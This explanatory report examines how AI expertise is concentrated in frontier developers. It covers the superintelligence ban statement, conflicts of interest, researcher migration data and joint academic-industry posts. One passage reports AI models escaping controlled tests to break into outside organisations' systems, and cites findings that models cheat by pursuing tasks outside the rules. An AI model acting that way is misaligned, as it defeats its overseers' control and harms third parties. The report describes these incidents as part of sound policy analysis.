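# Concentration of AI expertise inside the companies building frontier AI

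## Why does it matter who employs the experts on advanced AI?

Many of the people who best understand the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems work for the few companies that build them, or depend on those companies for research funding, computing power or permission to study the systems. Governments and the public need advice on how dangerous these systems are, and several recent proposals would let scientists' judgement determine whether anyone may build the most powerful kind of AI. If most of the qualified scientists stand to gain or lose from the answer, somebody has to decide how much weight to give their judgement.

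Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their main products are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To train one, engineers collect an enormous amount of text, code and images and have the network repeatedly predict the next piece of it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the network's predictions. Later rounds of training reward the model for following instructions and solving problems. Staff then test it, sometimes with outside help, and the company sells access.

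Training a model means adjusting its parameters a huge number of times, though each adjustment is simple arithmetic. A frontier training run keeps many thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, and the developer also pays for electricity, failed and exploratory runs, and the engineers who keep the system working. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so the cost of building a leading model has risen as models have improved. Few universities or public institutes can afford it, and companies build nearly all of the leading models. The people who run the training learn which methods worked, how the model behaved before its makers corrected it, and where it failed in testing. Much of that knowledge stays inside the company.

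### The Statement on Superintelligence

The proposal that relies most on scientists' judgement is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Signatories of the 30-word text call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only if there were "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support.

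The signatories are a mixed company. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize, alongside the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the musician will.i.am. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that, "according to its developers", has a significant chance of causing human extinction. (Even a prominent outside critic, then, leaned on the companies' own estimate of the danger.)

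In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, reads the statement as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, which would leave ordinary AI development alone.

The first of the two conditions, the consensus condition, requires broad scientific agreement on safety before the ban ends. The Statement does not specify which scientists must agree, and neither does the institute's announcement of it, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now appears on the institute's website under a later date. It is unclear whether staff of frontier developers, physicists or economists count, how large a majority makes a consensus, or who would do the counting.

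It is also unclear what the scientists would have to agree on. The Statement calls for consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March 2026 by a coalition of unions, religious groups and campaign organisations, repeats both conditions but asks for consensus that it "can be done" safely. The change of verb may be accidental, but the two questions differ. Whether superintelligence can be built safely is mostly a technical question, while whether it will be also depends on who builds it, how much pressure they face from rivals and what regulators let them skip. Machine-learning researchers have no special authority on most of those additional factors.

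The polls that accompanied the two documents also make the test less clear. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's survey thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Declaration's organisers report that 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted it prohibited "until proven safe", a condition that concerns the technology itself rather than what scientists agree on.

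Signatories hold different standards of safety. Bengio said that scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misuse or through the systems' own misdirected goals. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low but nonzero risk. Even if every competent scientist agreed that the chance of catastrophe was one in ten thousand, the two men might still disagree about whether that consensus met the condition.

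The policy analyst Dean Ball objected mainly to this clause. He told supporters that he would have kept quiet about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever", but that the "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, was surprised, since he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that reformers rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a 30-word text, but a weaker defence of the consensus condition in any law. A legislature can pick an age limit and accept some arbitrariness at the edges, whereas whoever picks the scientists may well determine their verdict.

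Two American lawmakers, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, have since taken up the prohibition on superintelligence but made it permanent, so no scientific consensus would lift it. Their bill, proposed in September 2026, would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. Who counts as an expert would still matter under the bill, because it provides for an advisory board of AI experts to give the agency "independent scientific and technical advice". The lawmakers' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not specify what would make a member independent.

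A British bill from the same month shows how much the choice of definition affects the choice of expert. Alex Sobel MP introduced it and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it covers AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to neutralise, displace or circumvent the relevant human authorities. Sanders and Casar's definition instead covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that has the ability to disempower humanity. A specialist in measuring AI abilities could say a good deal about whether a system meets the American performance test, but applying the British definition calls for people who know how authorities lose control.

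### Three kinds of expertise

Hardin's announcement includes the claim that leading AI experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years and a statement by Tegmark that "experts want to ban it". In sentences like these, "expert" can refer to at least three abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

General knowledge of machine learning covers how neural networks learn, why larger ones tend to do better, and what the known methods can and cannot guarantee. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has this knowledge, and so do thousands of people in universities. Researchers have published much of it, so people can learn it without a company's permission. It is enough to support some important claims, for example that nobody yet has a method for proving that a large neural network will behave well in every situation. It does not include how the newest model has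 behaved recently.

The companies that build the most capable AI systems hold most of the current knowledge about them, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. In July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Mondaq, the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests, and it found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three outside organisations. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests. Theory alone would not have revealed these three intrusions, which Anthropic found in its own evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also has some of this knowledge, though its staff can study only the models they can access. It has published findings on models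 that "cheat" by pursuing tasks outside the rules, and its research suggests that the cheating may become harder to detect as models improve.

Judging risk is a separate skill, which involves estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened, deciding how much evidence is enough, and thinking through what a careless operator or a determined enemy would do. Nuclear safety engineers, accident investigators and intelligence analysts practise it for a living, but a doctorate in machine learning teaches little of it. An engineer who trained a model may know a great deal about its weights and still be no better than anyone else at judging risk. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and signed the Statement, presumably knows more about how large organisations lose control of dangerous technology than most people who train neural networks.

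Whose views count toward the consensus condition depends on what kind of expertise "scientific" refers to. If it means general knowledge of machine learning, many people qualify, most of whom have never had inside access to a frontier model. If it means current knowledge of the most capable systems, the group is much smaller, and a large part of it works for companies that the ban would restrain.

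### What a conflict of interest is

Medical committees, which have dealt for decades with drug companies that pay doctors, use "conflict of interest" in a milder sense than ordinary talk, where it hints that someone can be bought. A 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as patients' welfare or honest research. The secondary interest is usually money, but *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* also includes helping a friend or colleague and avoiding harm to oneself.

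An AI expert has a conflict of interest when a tie, usually financial, could bias their judgement or make others reasonably doubt it, whether or not it does. Guidance from UNM Health Sciences, at the University of New Mexico, states that finding a conflict does not imply unethical conduct. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its trial, but she is not considered corrupt for owning them.

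Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, the Los Angeles Times reported. Scholz, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Both men have a conflict of interest, since the bill would stop work that their employers are paying for, but neither seems to have let it sway his judgement. Their statements show that people can speak against their employer's interests with a salary at stake, but two cases don't show how many of their colleagues privately agree and keep quiet.

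The direction of a bias is not always obvious. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. They may have been speaking candidly against their own interest. The warning may also have served their interest, by advertising the power of their products or by encouraging regulation that established companies can bear more easily than smaller rivals. Whichever reading is right, their word on the subject needs some support from elsewhere.

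Having an opinion is not a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* treats training, curiosity about a subject and ordinary academic employment as part of a scientist's proper role. A conflict arises when other people rely on the scientist's judgement and a lesser interest threatens to take priority over it. A professor who has believed for twenty years that AI is dangerous, or that it is not, does not have a conflict of interest on that ground alone. This distinction is harder to apply in practice, since someone who has built a reputation on a forecast has a good deal to lose if it fails. The definition applies to both sides, since a person paid by a group campaigning for a ban also has a financial tie.

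Ties also differ in strength. *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry*, which concerns European networks for treating disease, assumes that undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value. Shares or options in a drug company create a great risk because a good trial result can enrich the doctor directly. Large fees for advisory board work create more risk than small honoraria.

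### Five ties to a frontier developer

Five kinds of tie can connect an expert to a frontier developer.

| Tie | What the expert has | What the expert could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Pay for a job at the company, including a part-time job held alongside a university post (a dual affiliation) | The job, and the next one in a small industry |
| Equity | Shares or options, which a former employee can keep after leaving | Their value, if new rules slow the company down |
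| Research money | Grants, gifts or sponsored projects | Renewal, and with it the pay of students and assistants |
| Compute | A compute grant: computing time, cloud credits or model-use credits, free or at a discount | The means to run large experiments |
| Model access | Permission to study a model, from ordinary paid queries up to its internal weights and training records | The object of study itself |

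The last row covers a wide range of access. Anyone with a payment card can query a commercial model, and doing so hardly ties a researcher to the company. But access to the weights or training records depends on the company's continued consent.

Journalists and officials usually describe an expert by job title, which covers only the first row of the table. Ruth Hale, an invented example, is a professor of computer science at a public university. The university pays her whole salary, and she owns no shares in any AI company. She studies whether one frontier developer's safety training works. That company has given her a three-year grant that pays two doctoral students, and it supplies the cloud credits her group uses to run its experiments. It has also let her examine an unreleased model's internal workings under an agreement that it can decline to renew.

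Three of the professor's five possible ties are to the company she studies, and all three come up for renewal. A newspaper could still accurately call her "a university professor", and a parliamentary committee looking for someone outside the industry would be glad to find her. Suppose she finds that the safety training fails in a way that embarrasses the company. The company may well thank her and renew everything, and she may publish without hesitation. But while she decides how to word the abstract, she knows that two students' pay depends partly on people who will read it. By the medical definition, she has a conflict of interest whether or not this affects what she writes.

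An engineer who left a frontier AI company last year and now teaches may receive no salary, grant, credits or access from it but still own a lot of its stock. He has fewer ties to the company than someone with several small ones, but he may have much more at stake on a question that could halve its value. Counting an expert's ties is therefore not enough, because it also matters how large each one is and whether the question at hand affects it.

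Hale also faces a difficulty that the engineer does not. Her model access ties her to the company, but it is also the reason she knows anything that other professors don't. If she returned the grant, the credits and the access, she would be free of the company, but within a year or so her knowledge of frontier models would be out of date.

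## How many AI researchers have moved from universities to companies, and what happens to their work?

Ruth Hale, the invented professor who depends on one developer for a grant, cloud credits and model access, could also take a job there. Real professors have been moving to companies for more than a decade. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a start-up that grew out of his laboratory at the University of Toronto, and he joined the company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, treat that sale as an early sign of a general movement of AI research out of universities. They measure the movement with US government job records, which they say no earlier study of AI researchers had combined with publication data.

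### Job records for 42,000 researchers

Economists have usually tracked scientists through their papers, which name each author's institution. But a researcher who joins a company may stop publishing and so drop out of the data just after the move. Akcigit and colleagues therefore linked Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of academic papers, to a Census Bureau file compiled from state unemployment insurance records. The file covers more than 95% of private-sector jobs in the United States and gives each worker's employer and quarterly pay.

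To match papers to job records, the economists first searched for people with an author's name who lived within 50 miles of the author's institution. Common names returned several candidates. They then found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of businesses and kept the candidate who appeared on its payroll in the job records within two years of the paper's publication. This identified 63% of author-paper pairs. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field that person published in most was one of seven, which include machine learning, computer vision and language processing but also mathematical optimisation and data science. About 42,000 people met that test between 2001 and 2021.

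In 2001, 48% of these researchers worked in industry. By 2019 the share was 68%.

Universities still gained AI researchers overall, though industry gained more. In the data, the number in universities roughly tripled, from about 3,800 around 2000 to about 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew more than sixfold, from about 3,500 to about 22,500.

AI publishing shifted towards industry much less than researchers did. Industry's share of AI papers went from 27% to 32% over the same period, and its share of AI patents from 86% to 95%. So the roughly two-thirds of AI researchers who work in industry now produce about a third of the papers. This would complicate any attempt to apply the consensus condition by counting researchers, even before any argument about conflicts of interest. A survey of recently published authors would lean towards universities, while a survey of everyone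 who has ever trained as an AI researcher would lean towards companies.

Akcigit and colleagues also define "industry" broadly, as every employer outside two Census sector codes, one for colleges and universities and the other for business schools and computer training. Hospitals, banks and car makers all count. Someone who published one machine-learning paper as a student and has written payroll software ever since counts as an AI researcher in industry. The data leave out engineers at frontier developers who have never published. A professor who also works part-time for a company counts as an academic as long as the university pays more. The 68% is therefore not an estimate of the share who work for frontier developers. That share must be far smaller, and the study does not try to calculate it.

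### Who leaves, and for how much money

The share of university AI researchers who left for other employers each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to about 3.4% by the early 2020s. Most of those who left were young. The yearly rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6% among researchers under 40, and from 0.8% to 1.1% among those 40 or over. As a result, the median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37 over the period, while in universities it stayed at about 42.

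About 70% of the researchers who left universities were still in industry within five years of leaving. The rest could be a source of experts who know company practice but no longer draw a company salary.

The destinations changed after 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Among the under-40s, the yearly rate of moves to large old companies (at least 20 years old, with at least 1,000 employees) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues conclude that dominant firms were attracting young researchers with their data and computing power. They may well be right, but the age limit makes the result harder to interpret. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so some of the rise could reflect Google becoming an old company, depending on how the Census Bureau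 dates a firm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Facebook (now Meta) were too young to count as old at any point in the data.

Between 2001 and 2021, earnings for AI researchers at the 99th percentile of pay rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The gap between industry and university pay grew roughly 400%, from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists of all kinds, the same gap grew by 75%. At the 90th percentile, industry pay for AI researchers rose from about $236,000 to $517,000, while university pay hardly moved from about $184,000.

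These figures probably understate what companies offer. The Census file records wages, including income from exercised stock options and vested shares, but it omits unexercised options and any gain in the value of shares already held. This equity can give employees a financial stake in the company even after they leave.

Average pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22% in real terms between 2001 and 2021. The economists attribute much of the decline to a change in the group's makeup, as the growing field took in more doctoral students and adjunct teachers, whose recorded university earnings are low. Faculty pay across all subjects was nearly flat over the same years.

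None of this establishes that pay caused the departures. Earnings and exits changed most around the time of two technical breakthroughs, the 2012 image-recognition network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton and then the transformer. Both also made large computing clusters much more useful for research. A young researcher in 2018 who wanted to train large models had a reason to leave academia even at equal pay.

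### What happens to publishing after the move

Akcigit and colleagues estimated how moving to a company affects a researcher's work by comparing academics who moved to companies with academics who moved to other universities. For example, two machine-learning researchers might both be 34 and leave their universities in 2014, one for a company and the other for a different university. If their output followed parallel trends before 2014 and diverged afterwards, the divergence is a reasonable estimate of the company job's effect. Comparing only people who moved helps because they may be more ambitious or restless than those who stay, and because researchers in companies and universities differ in many ways to begin with.

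Economists call this design an event study because it lines people up by the year of the event rather than the calendar year. The researchers applied it to moves made between 2004 and 2018, matching people by field, age and year, and tracked their output for three years before and after the move. They excluded the year just before the move, when people looking for a job may already be working less. They included people who moved to industry only if they had spent the previous four years at a university and then stayed outside one for four years.

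Three years after the move, researchers who went to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison. The estimate is a change of −1.04 in the logarithm of yearly output, and e to the power −1.04 is about 0.35. The shortfall was about 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later and 59% the year after that, and it was still widening when the measurement stopped. Some of the early papers were presumably university work still going through review.

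For patents the figure is +1.84, a rise of 530% from a low base. In the year before moving, these researchers averaged about two papers and 0.06 patents, or roughly one patent every 17 years. After moving, they average about one patent every two and a half years. So a typical mover publishes about 1.4 fewer papers a year and gains about a third of a patent. The patent estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from roughly a doubling to an eighteenfold increase, while the equivalent range for papers is a fall of 57% to 71%.

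Many AI researchers who move from universities to companies publish nothing in a given year. Before the move, they had a 65% chance of publishing at least one paper in a year. Three years after it, that chance had dropped by 30 percentage points relative to people who moved between universities. By the same comparison, their earnings rose by 63%, against 23% for scientists in general who moved from universities to companies.

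The economists tested whether the two groups were already drifting apart before the move and found no sign of it, which considerably strengthens the case that the move caused the drop in papers. The test can't rule out that some people choose a company because they have lost interest in writing papers, in which case some of the drop would have happened anyway. The cause matters less for counting independent experts, because either way the researchers' newer knowledge no longer reaches the public through papers. It does matter for policy, because if the company job is the cause, different publication rules could bring some of the papers back.

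### A second measurement, from conference decisions

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. They took papers from 89 computer science conferences, which carry more prestige than journals in this field, and matched the authors to career histories from an online professional network. The resulting sample has about 150,000 researchers worldwide, a little under half of whom had lived or worked in the United States. They define "top firms" as Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. This group is much closer to frontier developers than Akcigit's "industry", although it includes IBM and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

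Three years after finishing their PhDs, 5% of 2005 graduates worked at one of the six firms and 26% were on the tenure track, the route to a permanent professorship. Among 2020 graduates, 11% worked at one of the six firms and 15% were on the tenure track. The shift was slightly larger among graduates of the 50 leading departments.

The study examines how companies choose people. Since 2017 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading AI conferences, has made public every submission, referee report and decision, including those for rejected papers. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10, and many papers in the middle could go either way. In a 2014 test at NeurIPS, another leading conference, a second set of reviewers rejected 60% of the papers the conference had accepted. Two researchers with equally good papers can therefore get different decisions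 largely by luck, and comparing their later careers shows how much acceptance affected them.

Accepted and rejected authors differed in more than luck, so the economists had to make the two groups comparable. For each of about 18,000 people submitting for the first time between 2017 and 2020, they estimated the chance of acceptance, p, from referee scores, age, education, publications and job history. They then gave each rejected author a weight of p/(1−p), so that an author whose paper had a 75% chance counts three times and one whose paper had a 10% chance counts about a ninth. They adjusted the weights until the rejected group matched the accepted group on average in all of these characteristics.

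Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points a year later and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. This is a large effect, since only around 4% of rejected authors moved in the unadjusted data. It was strongest among students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), at 9.4 points after three years, compared with about 2 points for established academics. Acceptance made young men more likely to join the big companies and young women more likely to take tenure-track jobs.

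The ICLR comparison concerns hiring. To measure the later fall in publishing, the economists tracked the papers of everyone whose first observed career move was either to a top firm or to a tenure-track post, for five years before and after the move. By the end of that period, those who joined firms were publishing about 57% fewer papers a year relative to the new professors. Their AI papers were down by 46% and their papers in the rest of computer science by about 65%.

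From that gap, Miserocchi and colleagues roughly estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record because researchers chose top firms over university posts, along with 1,978 in other areas of computer science. They are cautious about these figures because the researchers who went to firms had been publishing at an increasing rate before they left. The estimate overstates the loss if those researchers had temporarily raised their output to get hired, and understates it if their output would have kept rising steeply.

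Another reason for caution, which they don't discuss, is that the estimate compares each person who joined a firm with someone who got a tenure-track job, and universities create only so many of those. If the big firms had hired nobody, some of the people who joined them would have found no comparable post and might have published little anyway. Others might have taken posts that went to people who are now writing papers. The figure of 1,050 is better read as a scaled-up measure of how much less these people publish than as a forecast of how many more papers would appear if they all returned to universities.

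After moving to the top firms, researchers became more likely than the new professors to write AI papers in the most-cited tenth, although they became about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any cited work. Miserocchi and colleagues have not yet checked how much of the gain comes from coworkers citing one another. The fall in AI papers was smallest in language processing, the field that produced large language models, and largest in core AI and computer vision. Robotics, security, software engineering and programming languages also lost papers. The economists single out these four fields because their researchers build the tools for checking whether a system is safe and whether its code does what it should. They infer that universities are losing some of their ability to audit AI from outside. This is plausible, but they counted papers and did not measure auditing.

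Some of the unpublished work becomes patents, and some presumably stays in internal documents. Companies also sometimes refuse permission to publish. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, told the Washington Post he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers in the technology industry had barred them from publishing. He would not name the firms. His claim concerns policy papers and comes without documents, but it offers a reason for the drop in publishing other than a change in the researchers' own interests.

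Both studies found that researchers published roughly a half to two-thirds fewer papers after moving to companies, though the studies used different records and different definitions of a company. Neither has been peer reviewed. Akcigit and colleagues published theirs as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, a format meant for circulating research for comment. Both studies also cover only moves up to 2018. Akcigit's event study stops with people who moved that year, and Miserocchi's data run to 2023 but require five full years after the move. Their estimates of lost papers therefore come from people who changed jobs before Anthropic existed and before ChatGPT was released. Companies may have since become more secretive, or more willing to publish on safety, but the two studies can't show whether they have.

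### New PhDs since 2022

More recent figures for new PhD graduates appear to contradict the picture of a drain from universities to companies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics from the Stanford University institute HAI, takes these figures from a yearly survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total |
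|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 |

Between 2022 and 2024 the number of new AI PhDs rose by 22%. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia, 8 to industry and 6 to government, although Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia. This was a large change from the previous decade, when industry had taken most of the increase. Stanford HAI concludes that the change "challenges the narrative" of an exodus of experts or a "brain drain".

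The report gives two figures for the share of 2024 graduates who went into industry, 65% and 62.75%. Both are correct, but they use different totals. The 62.75% is a share of all graduates in the survey, including those who became self-employed, were out of work or reported some other outcome. The 65% is a share of only the graduates who went into the three sectors in the table, who make up 96.3% of the total (62.75 / 96.3 = 65%). The 2022 peak of 77% also excludes the other outcomes, so it is comparable to the 65%.

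Stanford HAI's figures mostly measure something different from the other studies, so they don't necessarily overturn those studies' findings. The figures record new PhDs' first jobs, in the years after both sets of publishing estimates end, while Akcigit and colleagues counted the whole AI workforce and the people leaving universities in mid-career. New PhDs could join universities while experienced researchers left, and the total in universities might rise or fall.

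First jobs in academia are often postdocs, and Miserocchi found that a good conference paper most affected moves to big companies in a group that included postdocs. Some of the 145 people who took academic jobs in 2024 will presumably be working at companies by 2029.

Even after the shift, two in three new AI PhDs went into industry, compared with about half in 2010. The number going into industry has been flat since 2022 (280, then 278, then 288). Companies may have hired as many new PhDs as they wanted, graduates' preferences may have changed, or companies may now prefer people with experience. The survey counts don't distinguish between these explanations. Stanford HAI's evidence does show that universities can still attract some young AI researchers.

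### The professors who left in 2026

Professors' departures make the news more often than postdocs' do. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that departures of computer science professors for leading AI companies had accelerated sharply that year. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese-language account by 张, lists several of them. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta in July, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic the same month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on academic leave in March.

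Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told The Information that the exchange between universities and companies is meant to let professors learn what only industry can teach, then return to teach it to students. He doubts that this cycle will continue, and expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He said that anyone with a company's research resources would find it very hard to go back to a university and work with badly equipped graduate students. His forecast is more pessimistic than the older data suggest, since about three in ten of those who moved to industry had left it within five years. But they were mostly young, and the Census records contain little evidence about tenured professors with a guaranteed post to return to.

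Some of the departing professors had worked on open models, which outsiders can download and examine. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford had developed a well-regarded open model, Marin 32B, and Jain had researched training methods for small open models. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, fears that losing such people to companies with closed models will weaken the West's position in open AI, where its main competition is Chinese. Their departure is also a loss for independent expertise, because outsiders who want to study a model's internal workings without a company's permission depend on open models and on people who know how to build them.

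The companies were also recruiting beyond computer science, including economists who study AI's effect on jobs. That summer, minutes after receiving the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he would take a position in OpenAI's safety division. Tiku reported that he was on leave from the university, while BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* described him as leaving it. The year before, he had co-written a paper on futures in which AI kills most or all of humanity. He told the Toronto Star that for him the best place to work on the problem was inside a machine-learning lab.

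In September Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding a nonprofit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported that he would be its scientific director. According to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, he set it up with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence instead of taking the OpenAI post. Its first ten million dollars came from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The institute plans to cooperate with OpenAI and other developers, but Tsimerman will not depend on any of them for his salary. It will also publish without waiting for peer review, to be quick, so a study that counts conference or journal papers may miss some of its work.

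Tsimerman would have been on a list of departures compiled in August but should not be on one compiled in October. Totals depend on such details, and they tend to grow as people repeat them. If a careful tally for 2026 came to 80 professors or somewhat more, it would look modest next to Akcigit's figures. American universities had about 12,000 AI researchers around 2020, and at an exit rate of 3.4%, about 400 of them would leave in an ordinary year.

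Comparing the tally with the 400 understates its significance, though. The 400 are mostly people under 40, many of them students or postdocs, going to employers of every sort. Eighty professors going to a handful of frontier developers would be a much more concentrated loss, from a group whose members rarely leave. At the 1.1% annual rate for researchers aged 40 and over, 80 departures a year would require a pool of about 7,300 people, and the number of professors who could get a job at a frontier developer is surely much smaller. If the list is accurate, a count of 80 would therefore be evidence that companies can now recruit senior academics at a higher rate than the older records show.

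A list of professors who have moved to companies wouldn't show how much of the rise is new and how much is better reporting, unless there were a count for 2024 or 2025 made in the same way. Journalists notice moves from Stanford and Berkeley more readily than moves from less famous departments, and they rarely report someone's return. The list would also mix people who resigned with people on leave, who may be back in two years and may still supervise students while they are away. It wouldn't show how much the professors will publish, either. If they behave like the people who moved before 2018, most of them will publish a good deal less, but professors with established reputations may be able to bargain for more freedom than a 30-year-old can.

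Researchers who leave for companies may affect the people they leave behind more than one would expect from the number who leave. Miserocchi and colleagues cite earlier work by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that when technology firms hired AI professors away, students at the universities they left founded fewer start-ups. If other kinds of teaching suffer in the same way, losing a senior professor would reduce the number of people who can judge AI systems some years later, including people who would never have worked for a company.

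## How common are joint university and company posts, and what are their effects?

Some professors who go to work for an AI company keep their university posts. In 2014 Google DeepMind hired all seven founders of Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, two start-ups that Oxford researchers had created. Three of the seven were professors, who stayed in their Oxford posts and did research at both places. *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, also reports that DeepMind gave Oxford several million dollars in research funding.

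The joint posts tied three people to DeepMind, but the research money went to the university, so it may also have tied colleagues and students who never worked for the company. Payments accompanied other hires too. Google gave $600,000 to Geoffrey Hinton's research group in Toronto shortly before it announced that it was buying his start-up. After Apple bought the company of Carlos Guestrin, a University of Washington professor, and put him in charge of its machine learning, his university gained a $1 million endowed chair in his name.

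### The forms a joint post can take

The Oxford professors apparently had split appointments, in which a person divides the working week between a university and a company. The division can be very uneven. In 2018 Yann LeCun was both Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, and he spent 80% of his time at the company, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018).

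A professor on leave works for the company while the university holds the post open, as Stanford did when Fei-Fei Li went to lead Google Cloud's AI work. A consultant keeps a full university job and sells the company advice or research time. Others join the company outright but keep a university title. It can be hard to tell which arrangement someone has. Akcigit and colleagues write that Hinton became an emeritus (retired) professor at Toronto when he joined Google in 2013, while Segye Ilbo describes him as keeping his professorship and moving between the two. Either way, he could still have signed his papers "University of Toronto".

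### Second jobs in the payroll records

The Census-linked job records that show researchers moving to industry also show second jobs. Akcigit and colleagues used them to count people whose best-paid job was at a university but who were also paid by an employer outside higher education. They compared the years before 2017, when the transformer appeared, with 2017 onward.

| Group, by main job at a university | Held a second job, 2001–2016 | Held a second job, 2017–2021 | Share of earnings from second jobs, 2001–2016 | Share of earnings from second jobs, 2017–2021 |
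|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 9.9% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| All researchers | 9.4% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All academic workers | 12.6% | 12.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Second jobs became more common among AI researchers while hardly changing elsewhere, but the rise was small. American universities had about 12,000 AI researchers around 2020, so a rate of 11.5% is roughly 1,400 people, and the increase of 1.6 percentage points is about 190. The economists give no margin of error for these rates. Comparing averages over two long periods also can't show whether the rise began in 2017 or years earlier.

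AI researchers were slightly less likely to have a second job than academic workers in general, but their second jobs paid much better. The figures for 2017–2021 imply that their average second job paid about 70% as much as their average university post, compared with about 30% for academic workers in general.

Akcigit and colleagues warn that they undercount professors' outside work. Their job records come from state unemployment insurance offices, which do not receive the tax form companies use to report payments to independent contractors. The data would therefore show a second job for a professor paid $150,000 as a part-time employee of an AI company, but not for one paid the same amount as a consultant. This could also distort the trend. If companies began putting their academic consultants on the payroll after 2017, the measured rate would rise even if no professor did more outside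 work.

The rule about the best-paid job also leaves out anyone who earns more from a company than from a university. The 11.5% therefore excludes the academics with the largest company salaries, who have the most to lose by displeasing the company.

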